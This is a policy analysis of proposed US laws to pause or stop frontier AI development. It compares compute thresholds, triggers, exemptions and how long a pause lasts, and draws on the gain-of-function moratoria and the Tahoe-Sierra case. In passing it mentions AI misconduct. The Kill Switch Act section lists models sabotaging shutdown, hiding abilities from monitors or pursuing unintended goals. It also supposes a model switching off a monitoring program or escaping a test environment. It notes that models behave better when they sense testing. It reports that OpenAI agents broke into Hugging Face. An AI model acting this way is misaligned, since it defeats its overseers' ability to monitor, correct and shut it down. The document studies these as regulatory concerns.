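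For a pause on training, the bigger problem with ability tests is probably timing. A developer can calculate the number of operations in a planned run before it starts, but can't test the model's abilities until some of the training is done. The law could require tests during training and stop the run if the model reached a given level, but by then the developer would already have a model with that ability. Ability tests therefore fit a pause on release better than a pause on training.

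In the EU, reaching 10^25 operations creates only a presumption that a model counts. Bertuzzi reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, support a "rebuttal mechanism", which would let a developer show that its model should not count. That is reasonable for a finished model, but in a pause a developer would have to prove that a model it had not yet trained would be harmless, and a lenient regulator could exempt most of the industry.

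A law can also name specific dangerous abilities. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected to this part of the Sanders and Casar bill in *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI for what tomorrow's AI might do* (2026), because the sponsors themselves attribute the banned abilities to AI that people already use. They do so in their release, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which says that AI models can break into computers, create new viruses and "automate research to build smarter AI". Sanders and Casar could reply that the bill is meant to stop a danger that already exists, but then this part of it applies to products now on sale, and calling it a precaution against future systems is misleading.

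### Superintelligence and "most domains"

Politicians' definitions of superintelligence differ widely. Sanders called it "an artificial mind smarter than any human" on X, Axios reported, but his bill sets a lower threshold. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September covered any system that could "match or exceed" people in a broad range of tasks, while the later release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted covers systems that exceed people in most domains. Under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a system need only match people in most domains, but it must also be able to work on its own for long periods and modify itself to get around human control, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A model that outperformed people at every desk job but needed a person to set each task might count as superintelligent under Sanders's bill but not under the Act.

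Before a court can apply "most domains", somebody has to choose which people to compare the model with. Suppose a regulator lists ten domains, and a new model beats the average adult in nine, the typical professional in six and the best specialist in two. The model exceeds people in most domains by the first two standards but not by the third. The list of domains matters as much, because if the regulator splits science into physics, chemistry and biology, a model that is good at science gains two domains without improving.

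Test conditions can also change the result. Suppose evaluators test how well a model works out the rules of unfamiliar computer games without instructions. The model solves 60 per cent of the games when the evaluators' standard software connects it to them, and 95 per cent with software that its developer designed to manage its memory of each game.

In a prosecution, the developer would cite the first score and the prosecutor the second. The second is more relevant if the law covers "systems", because a system includes the software around the model. But if people can solve every game in the set, even a perfect score would show only that the model matches them, which would help the prosecutor under the "match or exceed" wording but not under "exceeds". A prosecutor might also quote a developer's own claims, such as the OpenAI president's remark that Astra could qualify as AGI, but a company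 has reasons to praise a model on the day it releases it.

A better case would need results from many kinds of work, including long tasks with no answer key, such as running a laboratory or a company for a year. Evaluators would compare the model with specified groups of people who had the same tools and time. Such studies are slow, and a developer could release a new model before evaluators finished testing the old one.

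Congress could leave all of this to the new department, but the courts may give the department less freedom than the bill's sponsors expect. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for lawmakers, explains that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and concludes that Congress has to get definitions right itself. Congress can still explicitly authorize an agency to define a term, so that conclusion goes slightly too far. A bill that uses the phrase "most domains" would do well to say that the department chooses the domains and the human standard, because judges might otherwise choose them after a company has been charged.

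### Lists kept by an agency

An agency can also designate models or developers individually. The European Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk group even if the model is below the compute threshold. The criteria include the number of registered users, the number of parameters, and the size or quality of the training data, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The Commission's help desk says that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive".

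Designation can cover models that a numerical threshold misses, such as a small distilled model with dangerous skills. Developers can also check the list to see whether a model is covered. But the agency can list only models it knows about, and some of the criteria, such as the number of registered users, apply only after release. To stop the next frontier model, the agency would have to list developers and forbid each of them to train anything above a certain size. A new company could then train freely until the agency noticed it, and every listed company would have a reason to sue or lobby to be removed.

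### Territory

An American law could apply to training inside the United States, to American companies wherever they train, or to anyone who sells AI in the country. Each rule leaves a different gap. If the law covers only training on American soil, a company can rent chips abroad while its researchers stay in California. If it covers only American companies, foreign ones can continue training. Seven of the 33 models on Epoch's list came from Chinese, French or Saudi developers, so a law limited to American companies would have covered the other 26. Both models with listed training compute above 10^26 operations were American.

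The EU's AI Act applies to developers who offer models in the EU, wherever the developers are located, as Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* notes. A sales rule like this gives a country influence over foreign companies that want to sell there, but it has no effect on a foreign company or government that trains a model for its own use. A pause on training could combine all three rules and still cover only part of the world's AI development.

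### Exemptions

Some exemptions would hardly weaken a pause. According to Quinn Emanuel, a model that only plays chess or transcribes speech is too narrow to count as general-purpose under the EU rules, however much compute was used to train it. Epoch AI found no published models for biology, audio or game-playing trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a pause at that level would not have covered them anyway. Video generators are the main exception.

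A medical exemption is riskier if it depends on the developer's stated purpose than if it depends on the model's training data. A company could train a general chatbot on text from across the internet, add some medical textbooks and call it a medical model. An exemption for models trained only on, say, protein sequences and medical scans would be much harder to abuse.

Few universities could afford a training run of 10^25 operations, since the chips alone would cost $14 million. Those that could would probably have a corporate sponsor, so the bill would have to prevent the sponsor from using the result.

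Arnold and Bernardo suggest considering exemptions for small businesses, some start-ups and developers of open-source models, which anyone can download. They were writing about regulation in general, where these exemptions can spare firms a heavy burden at little risk. In a pause, an open-source exemption would let a developer train a new frontier model as long as it released the model as open source, and its competitors could then build on it. Arnold and Bernardo want any such exemption to be open to revision as the models become more capable.

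Exempting models already on sale avoids taking products away from users, but it gives developers a reason to release unfinished models just before the law takes effect. Congress could prevent this by exempting only models that were on sale when the bill was introduced.

A military exemption could change a pause more than any other exemption. A bill might stop all training above 10^25 operations in the United States until a regulator is ready, but exempt work on national defence. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The armed forces and other customers both want models that can write code, analyse documents and plan. A company could therefore train its next flagship model under a defence contract, use it in secure facilities during the pause, and prepare a public version for release when the pause ends. The pause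 would mostly delay these four companies' sales to the public, while developers without a defence contract would have to stop training.

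## What starts a stop

The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would begin when the bill became law. Most other federal bills on frontier models would not stop anyone until something else happened, such as a missed test, a bad audit or an accident, so some of them might never stop anything.

### Four triggers

| Trigger | Who acts | On what evidence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment | Congress, once | whatever persuaded a majority | the stop continues |
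| Approval requirement | a developer applies and a regulator decides | the developer's case that its system is safe | that developer stays stopped |
| Finding of danger | a regulator or examiner | results that show danger under a standard set beforehand | development continues |
| Emergency order | one official | early signs of serious harm, or harm already done | development continues |

Officials gather evidence before they stop a system on a finding of danger, but under an emergency order they stop it first and the developer contests the decision afterwards.

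The choice of trigger matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose developers finish 20 frontier models in a year, and 12 pass safety tests, two are found to be dangerous and six have inconclusive results. A careful regulator would hold back eight models if the law requires approval, but could stop only two if the law requires a finding of danger. Better tests would shrink the gap, but evaluators still have no reliable way to rule out some of the worst dangers.

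### Testing before release: the AI Risk Evaluation Act

S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would by default prohibit the deployment of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who wants to deploy one would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and give the department any material it needs for the tests, which could include the model's code, training data and *weights*, the parameters set during training. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025.

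"Deploy" here means to release or sell a model, or otherwise give outsiders access to it, so a company could train a model and use it internally without breaking that ban. But the duty to take part in the programme begins earlier, when a developer takes steps to start a training run.

Under S. 2938, the department would test the model, send the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend precautions, but it could not refuse a release. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer whose model did very badly could still sell it after taking part in the testing. The bill is therefore not quite an approval requirement, because the developer can end the stop by cooperating.

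Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) makes the same point about the department's powers but calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme", because developers would have to hand over information or pay a fine. It predicts that active regulation will follow. The bill prepares for that by giving the department 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing.

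The text is unclear about what happens if the department is slow. The ban on deployment has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply from enactment, but the department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Read literally, the text would pause releases of covered models until the department finished, however long that took, because nobody can take part in a programme that doesn't exist. A court would more likely decide that the duty begins when the programme does, but Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence.

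The fine is at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That minimum is less than 2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, so such a company might decide to pay it and release the model anyway. A court could impose a larger fine, but the bill doesn't say how much larger or on what grounds. In June 2026, Legisletter listed no action on the bill since it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced.

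### The 21-day wait in S. 5061

In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S. 5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill contains two small stops. One would require a company to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before releasing it. A company that handed over its model on 1 March could not release it until 22 March.

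The NSA could not extend the wait. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that a company would need no approval, would not have to fix anything the tests found, and could release the model even if the NSA had not finished. The firm calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The requirement works much like the invented reporting bill with its 30 days' notice, because a company could hand over the model while still running its own tests.

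The other stop applies to companies that skip the handover. They would face fines of at least $100,000 a day, but the attorney general would first have to give them seven days to comply. To comply, a company must both give the NSA access and withdraw the model from the market. The bill does not set a minimum time for the withdrawal.

Neither stop depends on whether the model is dangerous. A company that missed the handover would have to take its model off the market even if the model were harmless. Once the NSA had studied a model for three weeks, the company could release it even if the NSA reported serious dangers. S. 5061 is still stricter than current policy, because Executive Order 14409 lets companies choose whether to offer their models for government testing up to 30 days before release.

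### How the FRONTIER Act gained a stop

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that also contained the three-year freeze on state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the work on both. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that they published the draft days after Trump signed an order on voluntary reviews of frontier models.

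The draft relied mainly on disclosure and inspection. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would have required large developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, undergo an outside audit and not punish whistleblowers. The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office listed penalties and court injunctions for developers that failed to comply, but did not mention an emergency stop.

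Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill. They dropped the whistleblower protections, shortened the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and added a power to suspend a model. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a Canary Institute post comparing the two versions, calls this power "genuinely new machinery". Two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The disclosure may have made the suspension power easier to defend, though the sponsors could have planned it before then.

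The AI Kill Switch Act has the same date and a lower bill number, so the post isn't quite right to say that no earlier federal bill let anyone turn off a frontier model.

### A finding of danger: the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and cover models above 10^26 operations. The under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it.

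The wording of a prohibition is a poor guide to its strength. Under one clause, starting a year after enactment, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement contains little more than the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the fine for not filing is $10,000 a day.

The audits are more demanding. A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, would have to hire a licensed private auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. At least every six months, the auditor would report on whether the company's precautions ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. If they fell short, the auditor would recommend corrections and the company would have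 14 days to explain what it planned to do, but the model could stay in use.

An auditor that decides a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as an attack with a biological weapon that the model helped to design or a cyberattack that it carried out without meaningful human oversight. The secretary can act on such a risk before anyone is hurt.

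The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present even if the disaster is years away, so on that reading the secretary could act on almost any catastrophic risk. A developer would argue that Congress must have meant "imminent" to require some urgency, and a court might well agree.

Under the bill, the stop begins with a *provisional order*, which requires only a preliminary determination. The secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The developer can demand a hearing, where the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A *final order* requires a written finding of danger, and the secretary can issue the order only while a provisional order is in force. The finding therefore prolongs a stop that began as an emergency order.

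A company would find it hard to get around the order by relabelling a model. The order would automatically cover fine-tuned and merged versions of the suspended model, and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, so the company could not distil the suspended model into a smaller one and carry on with that one instead.

The greater weakness is in how a stop begins. The secretary "may" issue an order but never has to, even after an auditor's referral. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that only about five companies are large enough to need an auditor. Smaller frontier developers would report serious incidents to the under secretary, who would have no duty to pass the reports on. The post notes that the under secretary would also have no power to demand more documents.

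If the secretary did nothing, other officials would have little room to act, because the bill would let federal officials, including the president, restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through this power. In 2026 the administration restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI without such a law. Senator Mark Warner and four other senators criticised such case-by-case decisions in a letter (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would replace these decisions with one procedure, although officials could still cite other grounds for a restriction, such as export control.

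### An emergency order: the AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. A headline on Lieu's website, *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, links the bill to the Hugging Face break-in. But the sponsors' copy of the bill is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI's disclosure, so the news more likely drew attention to the bill than shaped its text.

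The bill would require companies to keep the technical means to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down. It covers models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from such models in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

The homeland security secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Any of these would count:

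- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

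Only the second requires harm. If a model sold to the public quietly switched off a monitoring program, the secretary could shut the model down the same day, even if nobody had noticed any damage. In that respect, the trigger is more sensitive than the FRONTIER Act's, which requires a risk of mass casualties or enormous losses.

Under Lieu and Moran's bill, the homeland security secretary can act only after an incident has happened. If tests showed that a model could help people make a nerve agent, the secretary would have to wait, but the commerce secretary could suspend the model under the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a broader power than the bill gives, to shut down AI "that can cause catastrophic harm".

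The exclusion for structured testing may not cover a model that breaks out of its test environment. The bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place "in a controlled environment", so the government could say that the test ends when the model leaves that environment. The company would reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which has no such condition.

The order would mostly affect use, because the actions the bill lists concern running the model and giving people access to it. "May include" suggests that the list is not complete, but a company ordered to stop training would surely challenge the order.

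Once in force, the order stays in force if nobody acts. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but asking doesn't suspend the order. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can then go to a federal appeals court. Orders under the Kill Switch Act have no expiry date, whereas those under the FRONTIER Act lapse unless the commerce secretary acts again. A company that defied a shutdown order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

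If Congress passed both bills as written, they might conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law authorises a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. The Kill Switch Act contains no such reference. The homeland security secretary could argue that a shutdown was a response to a past incident, but the usual reason to shut down a model after an incident is to prevent another.

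### Is an unused power to stop a pause?

If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act and the commerce secretary never issues an order, developers could keep training bigger models every year while filing reports and paying auditors. One could still call the law a *conditional pause*, because Congress would have decided in advance that development may have to stop and under what conditions. The law might also slow developers without an order, if they hold back risky models for fear of receiving one.

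Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten developed this idea most fully in their 2025 paper *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Countries would agree on a compute threshold above which development would need close oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developers' information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

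The condition makes the treaty easier to sign. A government that thinks AI will remain controllable can agree to stop if control fails, because it expects never to have to. One that fears losing control of AI gets a commitment before the crisis, when nobody knows which country would lose most from a halt. Because the treaty would also bind rival countries, it avoids much of the objection that one country would stop while the others carried on.

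The disagreement returns when someone has to decide whether the condition has been met. The country with the strongest model would have the most to lose from a finding of danger and would control much of the evidence. Tests might also make a model look safer than it is, since some models can tell when they are being tested and behave better. If the institutes waited for clear proof, they might get it only after a developer had built the dangerous model. A lower threshold for stopping would reduce that problem but make the sceptics less willing to sign.

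One argument for calling these bills ordinary safety regulation is that regulators in other industries can also order stops. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes and kept it out of service for 20 months. Airlines flew other planes in the meantime, and people don't generally call American aviation law a conditional pause on flying. Regulators can also recall a drug or close a factory, and manufacturers treat this risk as a normal part of business.

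The sponsors also describe their bills this way. Moran said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", according to the article on Lieu's website. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office, quotes him as wanting rules that keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the bill as flexible because it licenses auditors and leaves detailed technical standards out of the law. The text supports the sponsors' description, although sponsors may play down a bill's severity to win votes. An order would name one developer and its models, and that developer's competitors could continue.

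Both bills are better described as regulation than as prohibition. Neither meaningfully meets the prohibition test until an official signs an order, and that order would pause one developer's model. Whether the law will slow AI therefore depends on who holds that power and how willing they are to use it. The commerce secretary serves under the president, and the current president has rejected calls for a slowdown.

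The FRONTIER Act would be closer to a conditional pause if Congress replaced "may" with "shall", so that a finding of danger obliged the secretary to act, and made the order apply to every developer with a model of similar ability. By that standard, the treaty in the 2025 paper falls between the two descriptions, because it gives the institutes "authority" to stop development but doesn't require them to use it. Barten's earlier sketch, which Time published in November 2024, was stricter because the signatories themselves would agree to halt unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control.

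### How a company withdrew its own trigger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 contained a conditional pause. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous their abilities were and required stronger protections at each level. Anthropic promised to test a model during training, including each time its effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. If the model reached the next level before that level's protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were.

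In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed the next level of protection under the company's safety policy. It had those protections ready, so it switched them on and released the model. The policy affected Anthropic's work without causing a pause, which is how a supporter would want a conditional pause to work. An opponent could say that the company had simply done some safety engineering.

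In February 2026, after models had become much more capable, Anthropic replaced the policy and weakened the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is. If three companies are level and each will pause only when it is well ahead, none of them will pause, however alarming their test results are.

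The company that would lose by stopping had written the condition itself and could change it, as was also true of the promises by Meta and OpenAI that Sanders and Casar cite.

A law is harder to withdraw because Congress has to vote to repeal it, but officials can weaken its trigger without a repeal. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could raise the compute threshold until it no longer covered a given developer's models, although the bill says the threshold should cover models that present catastrophic risk. The homeland security department could narrow the Kill Switch Act when it updates the definitions each year. The AI Risk Evaluation Act protects its trigger better. The energy secretary may propose a new definition of the models it covers, but the change takes effect only if Congress approves it in a joint resolution that becomes law.

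## How long a stop lasts and what ends it

Some temporary stops end on a date written into the law. Others last until somebody acts. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, for example, would continue until a new department was running and had made its rules. If officials and lawmakers do nothing, only the second kind stays in force indefinitely.

### Who can end a stop

| What ends the stop | Who controls the ending | If nobody acts |
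|---|---|---|
| A date in the law | the legislature that chose the date | the stop ends |
| An agency's act, such as issuing rules | the agency, and whoever funds and staffs it | the stop continues |
| A vote of the legislature | a later majority | the stop continues |
| A scientific finding | whoever the law names to make the finding | the stop continues |
| An international agreement | the governments that negotiate it | depends on the design |
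| Nothing | a later majority that repeals the law | the stop continues |

Few of the federal AI bills set an end date. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would lapse unless the commerce secretary acted again. The testing programme in the AI Risk Evaluation Act would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50. Companies could release covered models only if they took part in that programme, so the stop on releases would presumably end with it.

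A stop that lasts until the legislature votes, like the one in Sanders's data-centre bill, is legally almost the same as one with no stated end, because Congress can repeal either.

A law that ends a stop based on a scientific finding would have to name a body to make that finding, such as the National Academies of Sciences, and specify how large a majority of its members must be satisfied. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence makes the end of its prohibition depend partly on scientific consensus but doesn't name anyone to decide when scientists agree.

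If a country stops until it gets a treaty, failed negotiations prolong the stop, whereas a stop imposed by a treaty may end when the treaty expires or members withdraw. The moratorium on commercial whaling shows how long an international stop can last. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set catch limits at zero from 1986 and promised a scientific assessment by 1990. Raising the limits takes three-quarters of the votes, which the whaling countries have never won, so the moratorium is still in force. Norway, which objected to it, and Japan, which left the commission in 2019, hunt whales anyway.

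The default also determines which side has to win votes. Suppose one law halts frontier training for two years and another halts it until Congress votes to resume. Renewing the two-year halt or lifting the open-ended one would take a new law, which normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. Forty-one senators could therefore let the two-year halt lapse or keep the open-ended one in place.

Lawmakers can combine a condition with a date, for example by stopping training until an agency issues its rules or three years pass, whichever comes first. The date protects companies from an agency that never finishes. It also gives companies that dislike regulation a reason to lobby against the agency's budget, since they can resume training after three years even if there are no rules. Without the date, the same companies would want Congress to fund the agency quickly.

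### Why the written length is a poor guide

Legislatures can extend a stop repeatedly. In 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years. It renewed the moratorium several times and made it permanent in 2016.

A stop can also continue after the government officially lifts it. In late May 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US Interior Department announced a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked it in June, and the department issued a new one in July. The department lifted the new moratorium on 12 October, several weeks early, but companies still needed permits under stricter safety rules. It approved the first permit to resume the affected drilling on 28 February 2011, about nine months after announcing the first moratorium and more than four months after lifting the second.

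The Sanders and Casar pause could have a similar second phase, because companies would need the department's permission to start training again. Even if the pause ended on time, a developer could spend months waiting for a decision on its plan.

### How long a new agency needs

President George W. Bush signed the law creating the Department of Homeland Security on 25 November 2002, and by 1 March 2003 the department had taken over most of its agencies. It could open this quickly because it combined 22 existing agencies with about 170,000 employees. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have no comparable workforce to inherit and would have to recruit specialists whom AI companies pay far more than the government does.

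The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates loans and other financial products, is probably a closer comparison, although it also took over staff from existing regulators. It opened on 21 July 2011, exactly a year after President Obama signed the law creating it. It had no director because Senate Republicans refused to confirm anyone unless Congress changed the bureau's structure. Without a director, it could not use some of its new powers. Obama installed one during a Senate recess in January 2012, and the Senate confirmed him in July 2013, three years after the law passed.

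A new agency usually takes longer to write its rules than to open. It normally drafts a proposal, sends it to the White House for review and publishes it for comment. It must then answer the significant objections, revise the rule and send it back to the White House before final publication. Major rules generally take effect at least 60 days after that.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 rules it examined had taken about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. Deadlines can speed up rulemaking. In 2006 Congress gave the homeland security department six months to issue interim rules on security at chemical plants, and the department published them the following April. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, 30 months after the law that required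 them, and they took effect a year later. The same law required a rule on small-business lending data, which the bureau did not finish until March 2023.

| Scenario | Agency opens | Rules | Total from enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: existing staff and interim rules | 3 months | 6 months more | about 9 months |
| Middle: the consumer bureau's mortgage rules | 12 months | 18 months more to issue, 30 to take effect | 2.5 to 3.5 years |
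| Slow: average of the 16 audited rules | 12 months | 4 years more | about 5 years |

On these figures, a pause that lasts "until the agency is running and has made its rules" would probably last between nine months and five years, with about three years as a reasonable central guess. The fast scenario depends on Congress permitting interim rules and the department finding enough qualified people immediately. The bill's sponsors would need to show why each is likely.

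Political resistance could extend the stop's total length well beyond five years. For example, the board that hears federal employees' appeals lacked enough members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022 because the Senate did not confirm replacements. Under the "fully staffed" condition reported for the House bill, a few empty posts could keep every developer waiting. Congress could also cut the new department's budget, or fail to pass one and cause a government shutdown that would stop much of the department's work.

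Lawsuits could prolong the pause too. The consumer bureau issued a rule on payday loans in October 2017, lenders sued, and the bureau later withdrew part of it. The rest took effect only in March 2025. The bill would also need to specify whether the pause would return if a court struck down the AI department's rules after developers had resumed training. Congress can also cancel new regulations by passing a special resolution, so members who objected to the department's rules might unintentionally extend the pause by canceling them.

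### The pause on gain-of-function research

On 17 October 2014, after mishaps with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new federal funding for some *gain-of-function* research while it wrote new rules for that research. Gain-of-function experiments give a virus or other pathogen new or stronger abilities.

The pause covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza viruses, or the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the respiratory tract. Researchers could still study naturally occurring viruses if they did not expect the work to have that effect. In answers to common questions, the U.S. Government (2014) added that computer modelling and experiments with isolated genes could continue, and that the pause was not meant to affect general monitoring of influenza.

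This pause applied to public funding, so a privately funded laboratory could legally continue. The government halted covered work under existing contracts but only asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, kept accepting and scoring new applications. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) said the agency would not provide new or continuation funding for covered work, though staff could help researchers redirect a project to experiments outside the pause.

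The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH initially identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. When the pause ended, NIH's director, Francis Collins, said that 21 studies had been paused and that ten of them had eventually received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Nearly half the projects had therefore restarted before the pause ended.

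The moratorium was to last until the executive branch adopted a new federal policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. Congress did not have to approve the policy. The government aimed to finish in less than a year. Its plan allowed six months for a biosecurity advisory board and the National Academies to consult scientists and produce recommendations, then three months to write and publish the policy.

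The board delivered its final recommendations in May 2016, after 19 months. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department spent most of that year turning it into a review procedure. The department published the procedure on 19 December 2017, and the same day NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause. It had lasted 38 months, more than three times as long as planned.

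An approval requirement replaced the pause, so NIH could fund covered experiments only after a department-level review. Discover reported that some influenza and MERS studies were still on hold, that other researchers would have to resubmit their proposals, and that some of the research was already out of date. If an AI company resumed work after three years, its half-finished model would probably be obsolete too.

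The moratorium could end once a policy was in place, even if no one had shown that the research had become safe. Collins said the new procedure was not "a particularly significant change", because officials had been approving individual experiments all along. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist, objected that the procedure did not explicitly require an experiment's benefits to outweigh its risks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, called the formal review a small step forward but thought it should reject such experiments, and he wanted the moratorium to cover privately funded research as well. An AI pause that ends once rules exist could have the same weakness, because a department could satisfy the condition by issuing lenient rules that don't make AI development any safer.

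### A second suspension of the same research

In May 2025 President Trump suspended federally funded work that might count as "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that he gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the existing policy. The office missed the September deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

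The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reported that the government shutdown that autumn held up the work. The shutdown may have lengthened the delay, but it started about a month after the deadline, so it cannot explain why the office missed the deadline.

The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. The suspension continued after that date because agencies still had to write guidance for applying the policy and set up an independent review body. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 180 days for the guidance, while NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists 120. If the agencies take 180 days, the suspension will have lasted about 20 months.

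Some of the suspended research will never resume with federal money. The policy prohibits federal funding for experiments that meet its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research and requires case-by-case review for those that might. A scientist whose project is prohibited could not have known from the original order that the temporary suspension would become a permanent funding ban. A developer subject to the Sanders and Casar pause would face the same uncertainty, because the rules that end the pause could allow or forbid its next model.

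### Tahoe-Sierra: 32 months or six years?

In a case about building around Lake Tahoe, on the border between California and Nevada, the US Supreme Court considered how to treat a long temporary stop. Runoff from development was feeding algae and clouding the lake's famously clear water. In 1980 the two states told a regional agency to set environmental standards within 18 months and adopt a land-use plan within another year. The agency soon concluded it could not meet those deadlines, and in 1981 it halted most building on sensitive land until it had a plan.

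The plan was still not ready two years later, so the agency adopted a stricter moratorium. It was supposed to last 90 days, but the agency extended it to eight months. Together, the two moratoria lasted 32 months, until April 1984. California sued on the day the agency adopted its plan, arguing that it did too little to protect the lake. A court then blocked the plan until the agency completed a new one in 1987. Both the court's order and the 1987 plan prohibited new construction on sensitive land, so the new plan did not end the restrictions.

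In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners sued for compensation under the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property. They argued that a law that prevented all economic use of their land was automatically a taking, even if it was temporary. Six of the nine US Supreme Court justices rejected that rule and held that courts should consider each case's circumstances, including how long the restriction lasts.

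Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, reasoned that land recovers its value once the government lifts a temporary prohibition. He also worried that if compensation were automatic, planning officials might rush their decisions or give up moratoria, and owners would hurry to build before the new rules arrived. The majority accepted that moratoria longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but it declined to set a limit.

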